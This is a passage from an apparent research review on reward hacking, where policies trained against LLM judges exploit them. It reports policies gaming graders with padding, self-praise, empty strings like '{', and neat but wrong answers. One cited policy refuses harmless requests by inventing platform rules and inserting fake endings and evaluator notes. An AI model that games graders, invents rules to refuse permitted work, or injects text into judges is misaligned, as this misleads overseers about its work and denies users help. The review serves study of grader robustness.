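Repeated wording can serve the same purpose as padding. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained to imitate people in conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, learned to write implausibly long replies, reaffirm details the other speaker had just mentioned, ask needless clarifying questions and repeat recent turns word for word. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. This suggests that the smaller judge's weaknesses were part of the cause. A reward based on length led to other exploits.

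In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found recognizable templates in the answers of policies trained against a reward model. The reward model had learned from comparisons labelled with the help of a lie detector, and honest answers to the questions often included bad news, such as a data breach. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for repeated patterns in batches of answers. Llama models tended to open with "Certainly" and close with offers such as "Would you like additional information?" Nearly all the answers from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". The patterns were milder in larger Llama models, but the trend with size was less regular for Qwen.

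The Qwen opening plausibly correlates with reward. An answer that begins "Unfortunately, I must disclose" is likely to go on to disclose something, and the labels usually favoured honesty over lies that the detector caught. Many of the templated answers were in fact truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect a stylistic shortcut that earns reward whatever the content, but they did not score the phrases separately or report how common they were before reinforcement learning. Some were already present by then, and in one example the 70-billion-parameter Llama model begins with "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose" both before and after that stage.

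ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are better documented because OpenAI examined both the reward and the policy. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate nearly 80 times that of all other responses. The word itself may not have caused the extra score, since it could have spread along with the playfulness that the reward was meant to encourage.

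OpenAI also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause and still overused these words, so OpenAI added an instruction against this to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

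## Self-praise and judges' preference for their own style

Self-praise is text in an answer that says how good the answer is, such as a stock phrase or a paragraph at the end of a story on how well it meets the request. Researchers often discuss it together with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote or text in its own style, but either can occur without the other. Praise written by another model may raise a judge's score, and a judge may favour its own prose when that prose contains no praise. To test whether self-praise raises the score, one can delete the praise and grade the answer again. A test for self-preference needs answers from at least two models and a separate measure of their quality.

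### Self-praise in ordinary training runs

Self-praise appears in training runs where nobody deliberately rewarded it. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang et al., 2025) describes creative-writing models that append long justifications of how well a text meets the user's requirements, even when it does not meet them. The paper compares two ways of training the open model Qwen3-32B-Base. One run used GRPO and a reward model that scored each text separately. The other used a reward model that critiqued two texts before scoring both, and a variant of GRPO that compared each answer with a randomly chosen one from the same group. Unnecessary explanations made up 22% of the average answer's length after the first run and 4% after the second. The figure was 10% for a model trained on example answers without reinforcement learning.

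The two runs differed in both grader and algorithm, so they don't show which one mattered. The run with the more accurate grader turned out worse. On pairs of creative texts, the first run's reward model agreed with the recorded preferences 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the second run's. Yet the first run's answers were largely unreadable, even though its policy scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, higher than any other model Jia and colleagues tested.

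Rubrics allow more specific self-praise, because an answer can claim to meet individual criteria. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, Yun He and colleagues saw models fool rubric judges with long self-evaluations and proposed extra criteria to counter them. Wang, Hao and colleagues list *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) among the systems that ran into exploits such as self-praise, flattery and padding.

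Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *OPD Before RL*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned from a larger model that could see the rubric. In one version, the policy learned to reproduce complete answers written by the larger model, which was told to earn the highest possible score without mentioning the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the policy's answers nevertheless contained phrases that referred to the rubric or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure or length. One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. An answer that described the derivation as present and the criteria as met got full marks, while another that gave actual formulas got 0.648.

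Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. Some of that loss may come from stricter marking, since requiring quotations can lower the scores of honest answers too. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the comparison because the unflagged answers kept their original scores.

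In the second version, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Reinforcement learning then used the same, equally exploitable judge, but by step 600 only 1.7% of answers contained the telltale phrases, and the average score was higher, at 0.894. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the larger model's complete answers already contained some claims of compliance, which the policy copied and reinforcement learning amplified. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score in another run, the policy learned to write outlines that listed what a good answer should discuss without discussing it. Their detection rule, which can also catch legitimate advice, flagged 42.6% of answers by step 896, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

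### Judges that reason before they mark

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge that reasons before marking an answer is harder to fool. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It marked about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these marks to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a mark directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and marks (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded marks close to the gold judge's.

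Each judge then served as the grader for three instruction-tuned policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge learned to reward hack. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none of these weights prevented reward hacking.

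With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The experiment's design assumes that the gold judge's score measures true quality, and by that measure the training had succeeded.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, claiming that a platform's rules forbade them. It added text suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by what looked like an evaluator's note approving the refusal. It then invented rules that banned what the user had asked for, and repeated that the refusal was correct. In the published example, the user asked for a short essay about personal habits. The gold judge treated the invented rules as real in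 its reasoning, found nothing manipulative and gave the answer a 9.

Self-praise is only one part of this exploit. The invented rules give the judge a reason to treat a refusal as the right answer, and the false ending may make the praise look like somebody else's opinion. The false ending is a form of prompt injection, in which text submitted for processing is disguised as instructions or surrounding material. Liu and colleagues did not measure the parts separately, so the study doesn't show how much the praise contributed. The judge's prompt already marked where the answer began and ended and called for very low marks for answers crafted to win high ones. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

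The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%. Of the 28 models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher. On the benchmark's harder questions, which include programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies' high marks from the gold judge may have had another cause, since those policies did less well on Arena-Hard and the close reading covered only the Llama policy.

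A judge that compares two answers was no safer. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge of this kind, with each answer's reward equal to its win rate against the rest of its group. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions. It praised its answers repeatedly, inserted false endings and expanded the user's request with requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the other answer down for missing them. The scores are corrected for style. Without the correction they were 99.2% and 97.2%, but even with it the policy stayed near the top of both rankings. The result makes it less likely that pairwise comparison alone explains the lower rate of self-justification in *Writing-Zero*.

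### Why agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

In this study, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether training a policy against that judge would lead to reward hacking. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's marks for its policies |
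|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | very high |

The judge that agreed most with the gold judge still led to reward hacking, while the distilled 4B judge agreed with it less than the plain 14B judge did. The last two rows differ from the others in access to the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against judges distilled from shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, received lower gold marks on average. Judge size may also set a limit, because the gold marks of policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually fell.

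Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning process can be critical. The Llama outputs suggest a less favorable explanation, which is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge may also learn its mistakes, so a policy that learns to exploit the trained judge also exploits the gold judge. Policies trained against the other judges would then exploit weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, and it could penalize them. This would be another case of a gold check that shares the grader's bias. It cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 was fooled too and had supplied none of the reasoning.

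### Separating self-preference from deserved preference

None of these exploits requires a judge to favour its own writing. Self-preference is also harder to measure, because a judge that often picks its own answers may simply have written better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by adding a gold panel of three models from other families: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure is:

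self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold panel's win rate for the same answers

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It preferred them to those of Llama-3.1-70B on 52.3% of prompts, while the gold panel preferred them on 54.5%. The Llama model preferred the Qwen answers on only 50.0%, so without the panel, the two models' rates would suggest mild favouritism by Qwen.

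Other judges did overrate themselves. When Llama-3.1-8B, before any training to follow instructions, was paired with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its figure for its own answers was 21.6 points higher than the gold panel's. The larger model's gap was 0.4 points. Reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

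The measure is least reliable for weak judges. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gap of 41.7 points when it judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Answers from such a small model presumably deserve to win very rarely. A judge that chose at random would still pick them half the time, so the gap would be almost 50 points even though the judge had no preference for its own text. The finding that small models are more biased therefore does not separate self-preference from poor judgment.

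The effect of a bias on the win rate also depends on the quality gap between the two models. Chen and colleagues model the log-odds that a judge picks its own answer as the quality gap plus the bias. A bias of 0.4 then raises the win rate from 50% to about 60% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% when the judge's own answers are much better. A small change in win rate can therefore reflect a substantial bias.

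The gold panel is fallible. On 100 prompts, it gave the stronger model a 66% win rate, close to the human annotators' 63%, but it agreed with them on only 74% of individual comparisons. Differences of two or three points are therefore hard to interpret, though a 20-point difference between otherwise capable judges is more convincing.

### Style and familiarity

Self-preference could arise because a judge favours familiar text, even if it can't identify who wrote an answer. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive word a high probability. If it gives every word a probability of one quarter, for example, the perplexity is 4. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it chose words to which it gave a high probability.

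This explanation matters for training because a policy cannot change who wrote its answers but can learn to write in a style familiar to the judge. Chen and colleagues found indirect support for it. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Some of the preference remained, so it may also depend on content. Rewriting by a strong model could also have narrowed the quality gap between the answers, which would shrink the measured preference of a judge that was merely unreliable.

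Shared training data had a similar effect. After Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, their self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own instruction-trained versions. Models with the same training probably find each other's answers more familiar, but they may also write more similar answers, which would give a judge fewer differences on which to base a preference. Neither experiment isolates the effect of perplexity. Doing so would require answers with the same content but different perplexity for the judge, and a check that the judge favors the lower-perplexity version more than human readers do.

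### Do policies learn their judge's style?

Studies have established that some judges show self-preference, but not that policies exploit it in training. An experiment could test for this by training copies of one policy against judges from different model families and checking whether each copy came to write more like its own judge than like the others. It would also have to rule out that the judge's style is simply better. None of the training studies discussed here made this comparison.

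The size of a judge's self-preference is also a poor predictor of how strongly it would push a policy, because a bonus shared by every answer in a GRPO group has no effect on training. If the policy is a copy of the judge, all its answers may earn the same bonus for style. A policy from another family would be pushed toward the judge's style only if some of its answers already resembled that style more than others did. It is therefore more useful to measure how much the judge's score changes across the styles the policy actually produces.

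A model trained against its own verdicts may learn to exploit a bias other than self-preference. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems and judged the answers themselves, with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The paper attributes this to the judge's tendency to grade plausibility instead of correctness. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own solution before giving a verdict. A simple preference for its own style should have persisted after that change, because the judge could still see the answer.

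## Empty strings and plausible wrong answers that graders accept

A grader can accept wrong answers that no person would accept, such as a lone colon, as well as ones that would fool a careful reader, such as a tidy solution with a mistake in the middle. Developers can block an empty string once they know about it. Plausible errors are harder to remove because, to reject them, a grader must have the correct answer or work it out.

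### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the finished policy's answers consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were sentences such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier marked about 90% of the answers correct.

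Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten strings of this sort as answers to questions from five test sets. The strings included a blank space, punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. The prompt for general-purpose models told them to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. These are the false-positive rates, averaged over all strings and test sets, with the highest rate for any one string on any one set:

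| Grader | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to verify) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer to up to 24.4% of questions, and a blank space to up to 35.9%, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Its highest acceptance rate was for a sentence about solving the problem step by step.

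Larger graders were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, false positives rose between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the submitted answer. The two usually match, so the grader outputs "yes" whatever the policy wrote. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, making it harder for the grader to solve, the 72-billion-parameter model's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the only cause.

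Asking the grader to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate on one general set from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### The retrained grader

To build a more resistant verifier, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 answers labelled right or wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically says what the solution will do without doing it. They labelled all these sentences as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added examples.

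The resulting verifier, Master-RM-7B, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%. An earlier verifier, trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 answers, had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, so most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary verification training. Adding the truncated solutions mainly lowered the highest rate, which was 11.5% for the earlier verifier. On VerifyBench, a test of ordinary verification, Master-RM-7B scored 94.5%, close to the earlier verifier's 95.0%.

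As Gupta and Joshi point out, Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the new verifier. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which Li and colleagues did train policies against a retrained judge. With the original judge, policies collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics, mostly onto empty outputs. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on strings found by searching for its weaknesses, which prevented every such collapse on the two datasets they used. However, another search found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time.

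### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Training a grader to verify answers does not always make it safer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several verifiers. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average, so the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the rechecker, the policy's best average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

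They then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But a policy trained against this better verifier learned to exploit it by writing a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward jumped while its scores from GPT-4o, the gold check, fell. Its best average before the collapse was 55.6, hardly better than with rules alone. Training with the original model, before fine-tuning, showed no such problem.

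Huang and colleagues also tested both models on 13 families of empty or deceptive answers and found little difference in average acceptance rates. The fine-tuned model accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time and the original 23.6%, but the fine-tuned model accepted gibberish less often. The difference is much clearer for individual strings. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. A policy needs only one string that works, and an average over many similar strings can hide it.

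Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned policies to produce such strings occasionally, then trained the policies against both models. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The order in which a policy finds the strings also depends on how often it already writes them.

Accuracy tests and the training that improves accuracy both use real attempts at a problem, which rarely consist of a single bracket. A verifier can therefore get better at distinguishing 1/2 from 1/3 while getting worse at rejecting "{".

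One kind of verifier, xVerify, held up in both tests. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against its 3-billion-parameter version, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold check's. They think written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. Omitting the reasoning can't be enough on its own, because the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered only "yes" or "no" and still accepted empty strings. xVerify's training on right and wrong answers probably matters too.

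### Newer judges

The evidence on newer graders is encouraging but limited. Lyu and colleagues tested seven open graders on 14 strings, trying each string on 471 problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the strings. The smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems.

These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 24.2% of competition-style MATH problems. Lyu and colleagues measured 86% for the same model with a different prompt and a similar set of problems. Testing a fixed list of strings also gives only a lower limit on what a grader will accept. Gupta and Joshi searched judges' own likely outputs and found strings with false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairs. Strings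 that a policy could more realistically produce had false-positive rates of 27.5–58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on judges based on Qwen or Gemma.

### A GPT-4o judge that rewarded presentation

A policy can also mislead a judge that has the correct answer by submitting a full but wrong response. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found this by accident while comparing 16 combinations of model and reward. In one, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its responses with the reference answers. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the share of responses judged correct climbed to roughly 95%, both on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA, a question set that Su kept out of training.

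On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Five repeated gradings all gave acceptance rates between 32% and 34%, so the result was not due to noise. Su does not explain why the acceptance rate is so far below the peak of the training curve. The responses had become longer and full of headings and bullet points, often with an invented section called "Key context".

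To isolate the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure responses from several models without changing their answers, then graded them again. The acceptance rate for the untrained Qwen3-4B rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA. Su reports no check that the rewriting left the facts unchanged, and GPT-4o may have corrected some of them. The exploiting policy's acceptance rate rose ten points on SimpleQA and fell four on HotpotQA, which only partly fits Su's view that its responses already had the format the judge was most likely to accept.

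Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which included worked examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt to check whether the two answers meant the same thing. The exploit did not appear in any later run, but it had appeared in only one of the first 16, so this is weak evidence that the new prompt solved the problem.

### Wrong answers that look right

Without a reference answer, a judge must either read an answer or solve the problem itself to decide whether the answer is correct. In the self-judging experiment of *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, described earlier, a Qwen3 policy wrote four answers to each GSM8K question and judged them itself. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, using direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers without GRPO's sampling loop. Its acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while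 its accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The experiment kept accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning.

Almost all of the apparent progress came from wrong answers that the judge accepted. In one run, the judge, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before the policy was trained and 91% afterwards. The newly accepted answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was faulty. When the reward was instead exact agreement with the reference, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, which suggests that using the judge as the reward caused the gap to grow.

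Judges that were not used in training also accepted many of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% after it, while the rate for Qwen3-14B rose from 57% to 77%. An ensemble of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three agreed passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the most favourable run. The ensemble had passed 44% before training, so much of the weakness predated training.

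All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Correlation between their errors therefore explains only a small part of the ensemble's failures, and most occurred because each judge readily accepted wrong answers on its own. Using the ensemble as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that had not contributed to the reward also accepted more of them.

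### The limit on the gap

The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy has two parts. Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen it, and correct answers that it rejects narrow it:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals 1 − accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.20 the gap can't exceed 0.80, and in the experiment it reached 0.74. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 before training, so there were few wrong answers for the judge to overrate, and the gap after training was only 0.09.

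The bound holds for any judge because an acceptance rate can't exceed 1. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also uses it to forecast the gap after training, based on the accuracy measured beforehand. That works only if training leaves accuracy unchanged. In Wang's experiments with school mathematics, described earlier, one policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while its judge came to accept everything. The forecast would have limited the gap to 0.67, but the gap reached 0.98.

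### Making the judge answer first

Changing the order in which the judge worked helped. Suppose the right answer is 36 and the policy submits 42 with tidy working. A judge that reads the working first may repeat its mistake, even if the prompt tells it to recompute the solution. In a test on 128 questions, a judge with such a prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. The judge could see the submitted answer in both cases.

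If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The independent judge's actual rate was lower because two solvers who both go wrong often arrive at different numbers. The judge that was supposed to recompute the solution had a rate of 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so it can't have been working independently.

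The method also worked as a training reward in a version where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which removed the false progress, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the task. Here it could reason and was right 93% of the time, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, managed 20%. In effect the judge was writing its own answer key, which would be less reliable on problems near the limit of its ability. On programming tasks, where the judge selected the best of 16 programs, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23 but raised it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most essays and medical advice. (Debate,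 in which a second model argues against the answer, is another possible remedy.)

Having a judge solve the problem first helps only if it then checks the policy's answer. The large verifiers that accepted blank answers may have solved the question themselves, then compared their own solution, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference.

### Credit for criteria an answer does not meet

A rubric for open-ended questions splits grading into separate criteria, and the judge can be wrong about each one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria for which a policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of these credits that all three models on their gold panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical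 questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. If a criterion required an answer to tell the patient to stop a drug and call a doctor, a judge might accept an answer that mentioned only stopping the drug, infer the advice from a remark that the symptoms were serious, or accept a general passage about drug safety. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to produce more of what both judges already tended to accept.

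Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this verifier failure from rubric-design failure, in which the judge applies the rubric correctly and the answer still gets worse. A better judge can correct only the verifier failure. In a sample of their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer contains something, and 8.6% to criteria that check whether a claim is true or something undesirable is absent. During training on medical questions with the strong judge, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%, a slight fall.

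When judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the medical answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. Overall quality fell less under the strong judge than under the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions. These runs don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Testing that directly would require changing the rubric weights and training again, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

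### What a policy inherits from its judge

A grader's mistake does lasting damage if it affects the policy's answers to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". They earned a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

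When a grader rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the policy learned that answer for that question and little else. In the clearest test, the grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern a policy could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

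The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This helps explain why empty strings are so damaging, since the same string can earn a reward on almost any question. The policy in the GSM8K experiment must also have learned something general, because the judge accepted a larger share of its answers to problems it had not trained on.

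A policy can also learn to refuse a whole category of questions when its judge rejects correct answers to them. Yue and Vance made their judges strict so that policies would learn to admit ignorance. At the strictest setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy trained against it then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which had been in the training questions, but still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten them.

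To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left everything else unchanged. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would, the policy refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were "correct" and 90% when all were "incorrect". Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges shared the doubt. The two policies trained on their joint verdict refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could have named correctly.

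## Which bias a policy finds first

A grader usually has several weaknesses. A verifier that accepts a lone "{" may also accept "Thought process:", and a judge that favors Markdown may also favor self-praise. But a policy tends to exploit one weakness well before the others. To find out what determines the order, researchers have added biases of known size to a grader and measured the flaws of real judges before training.

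### Planting one bias at a time

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who ran the self-praise experiment described earlier, call their training environment CHERRL. One judge gives each answer a clean score from 0 to 1, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has one chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers track the clean score separately. They took prompts from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which provided medical questions. On each set they planted four biases in separate runs, giving the bonus for certain words (such as "empower" or "feel free"), a warm closing phrase, a three-part format or self-praise.

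Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The researchers place the onset at the step where the total score exceeds the clean score by about 0.1 and the feature has become common among the top-scoring answers. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means about one answer in five receives the bonus.

| Prompts | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
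| medical | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| medical | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| medical | three-part format | – | none |
| instructions | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| instructions | three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| instructions | warm closing | – | none |

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, although every bonus was the same size. Wang, Hao and colleagues link this to how strongly each feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps. They measure the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means no association. Self-praise had a ratio just over 0.5, so it was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and it had the latest onset on both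 sets of prompts.

The covariance result earlier in the report suggests why. Training first favors features that correlate with a higher total score. When a feature appears mainly in weak answers, those answers get the bonus but tend to have lower clean scores, so the feature's net gain is less than 0.5.

The evidence for this link is weak. The order matches perfectly within each set of prompts, but each set has only three points, each from one run. The order also doesn't hold across the two sets at other bonus sizes. With a bonus of 1.0, the three-part format had an odds ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while the favored words in medical answers had a lower ratio, 0.87, and a much earlier onset, at step 70. The odds ratio also ignores how common a feature is, so a feature in one answer out of a thousand can have the same ratio as a feature in one answer out of three.

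The researchers suspect that the two runs without hacking needed more steps to find the bonus, because the policy seldom wrote warm closings when following instructions or three-part answers to medical questions. They did not test this.

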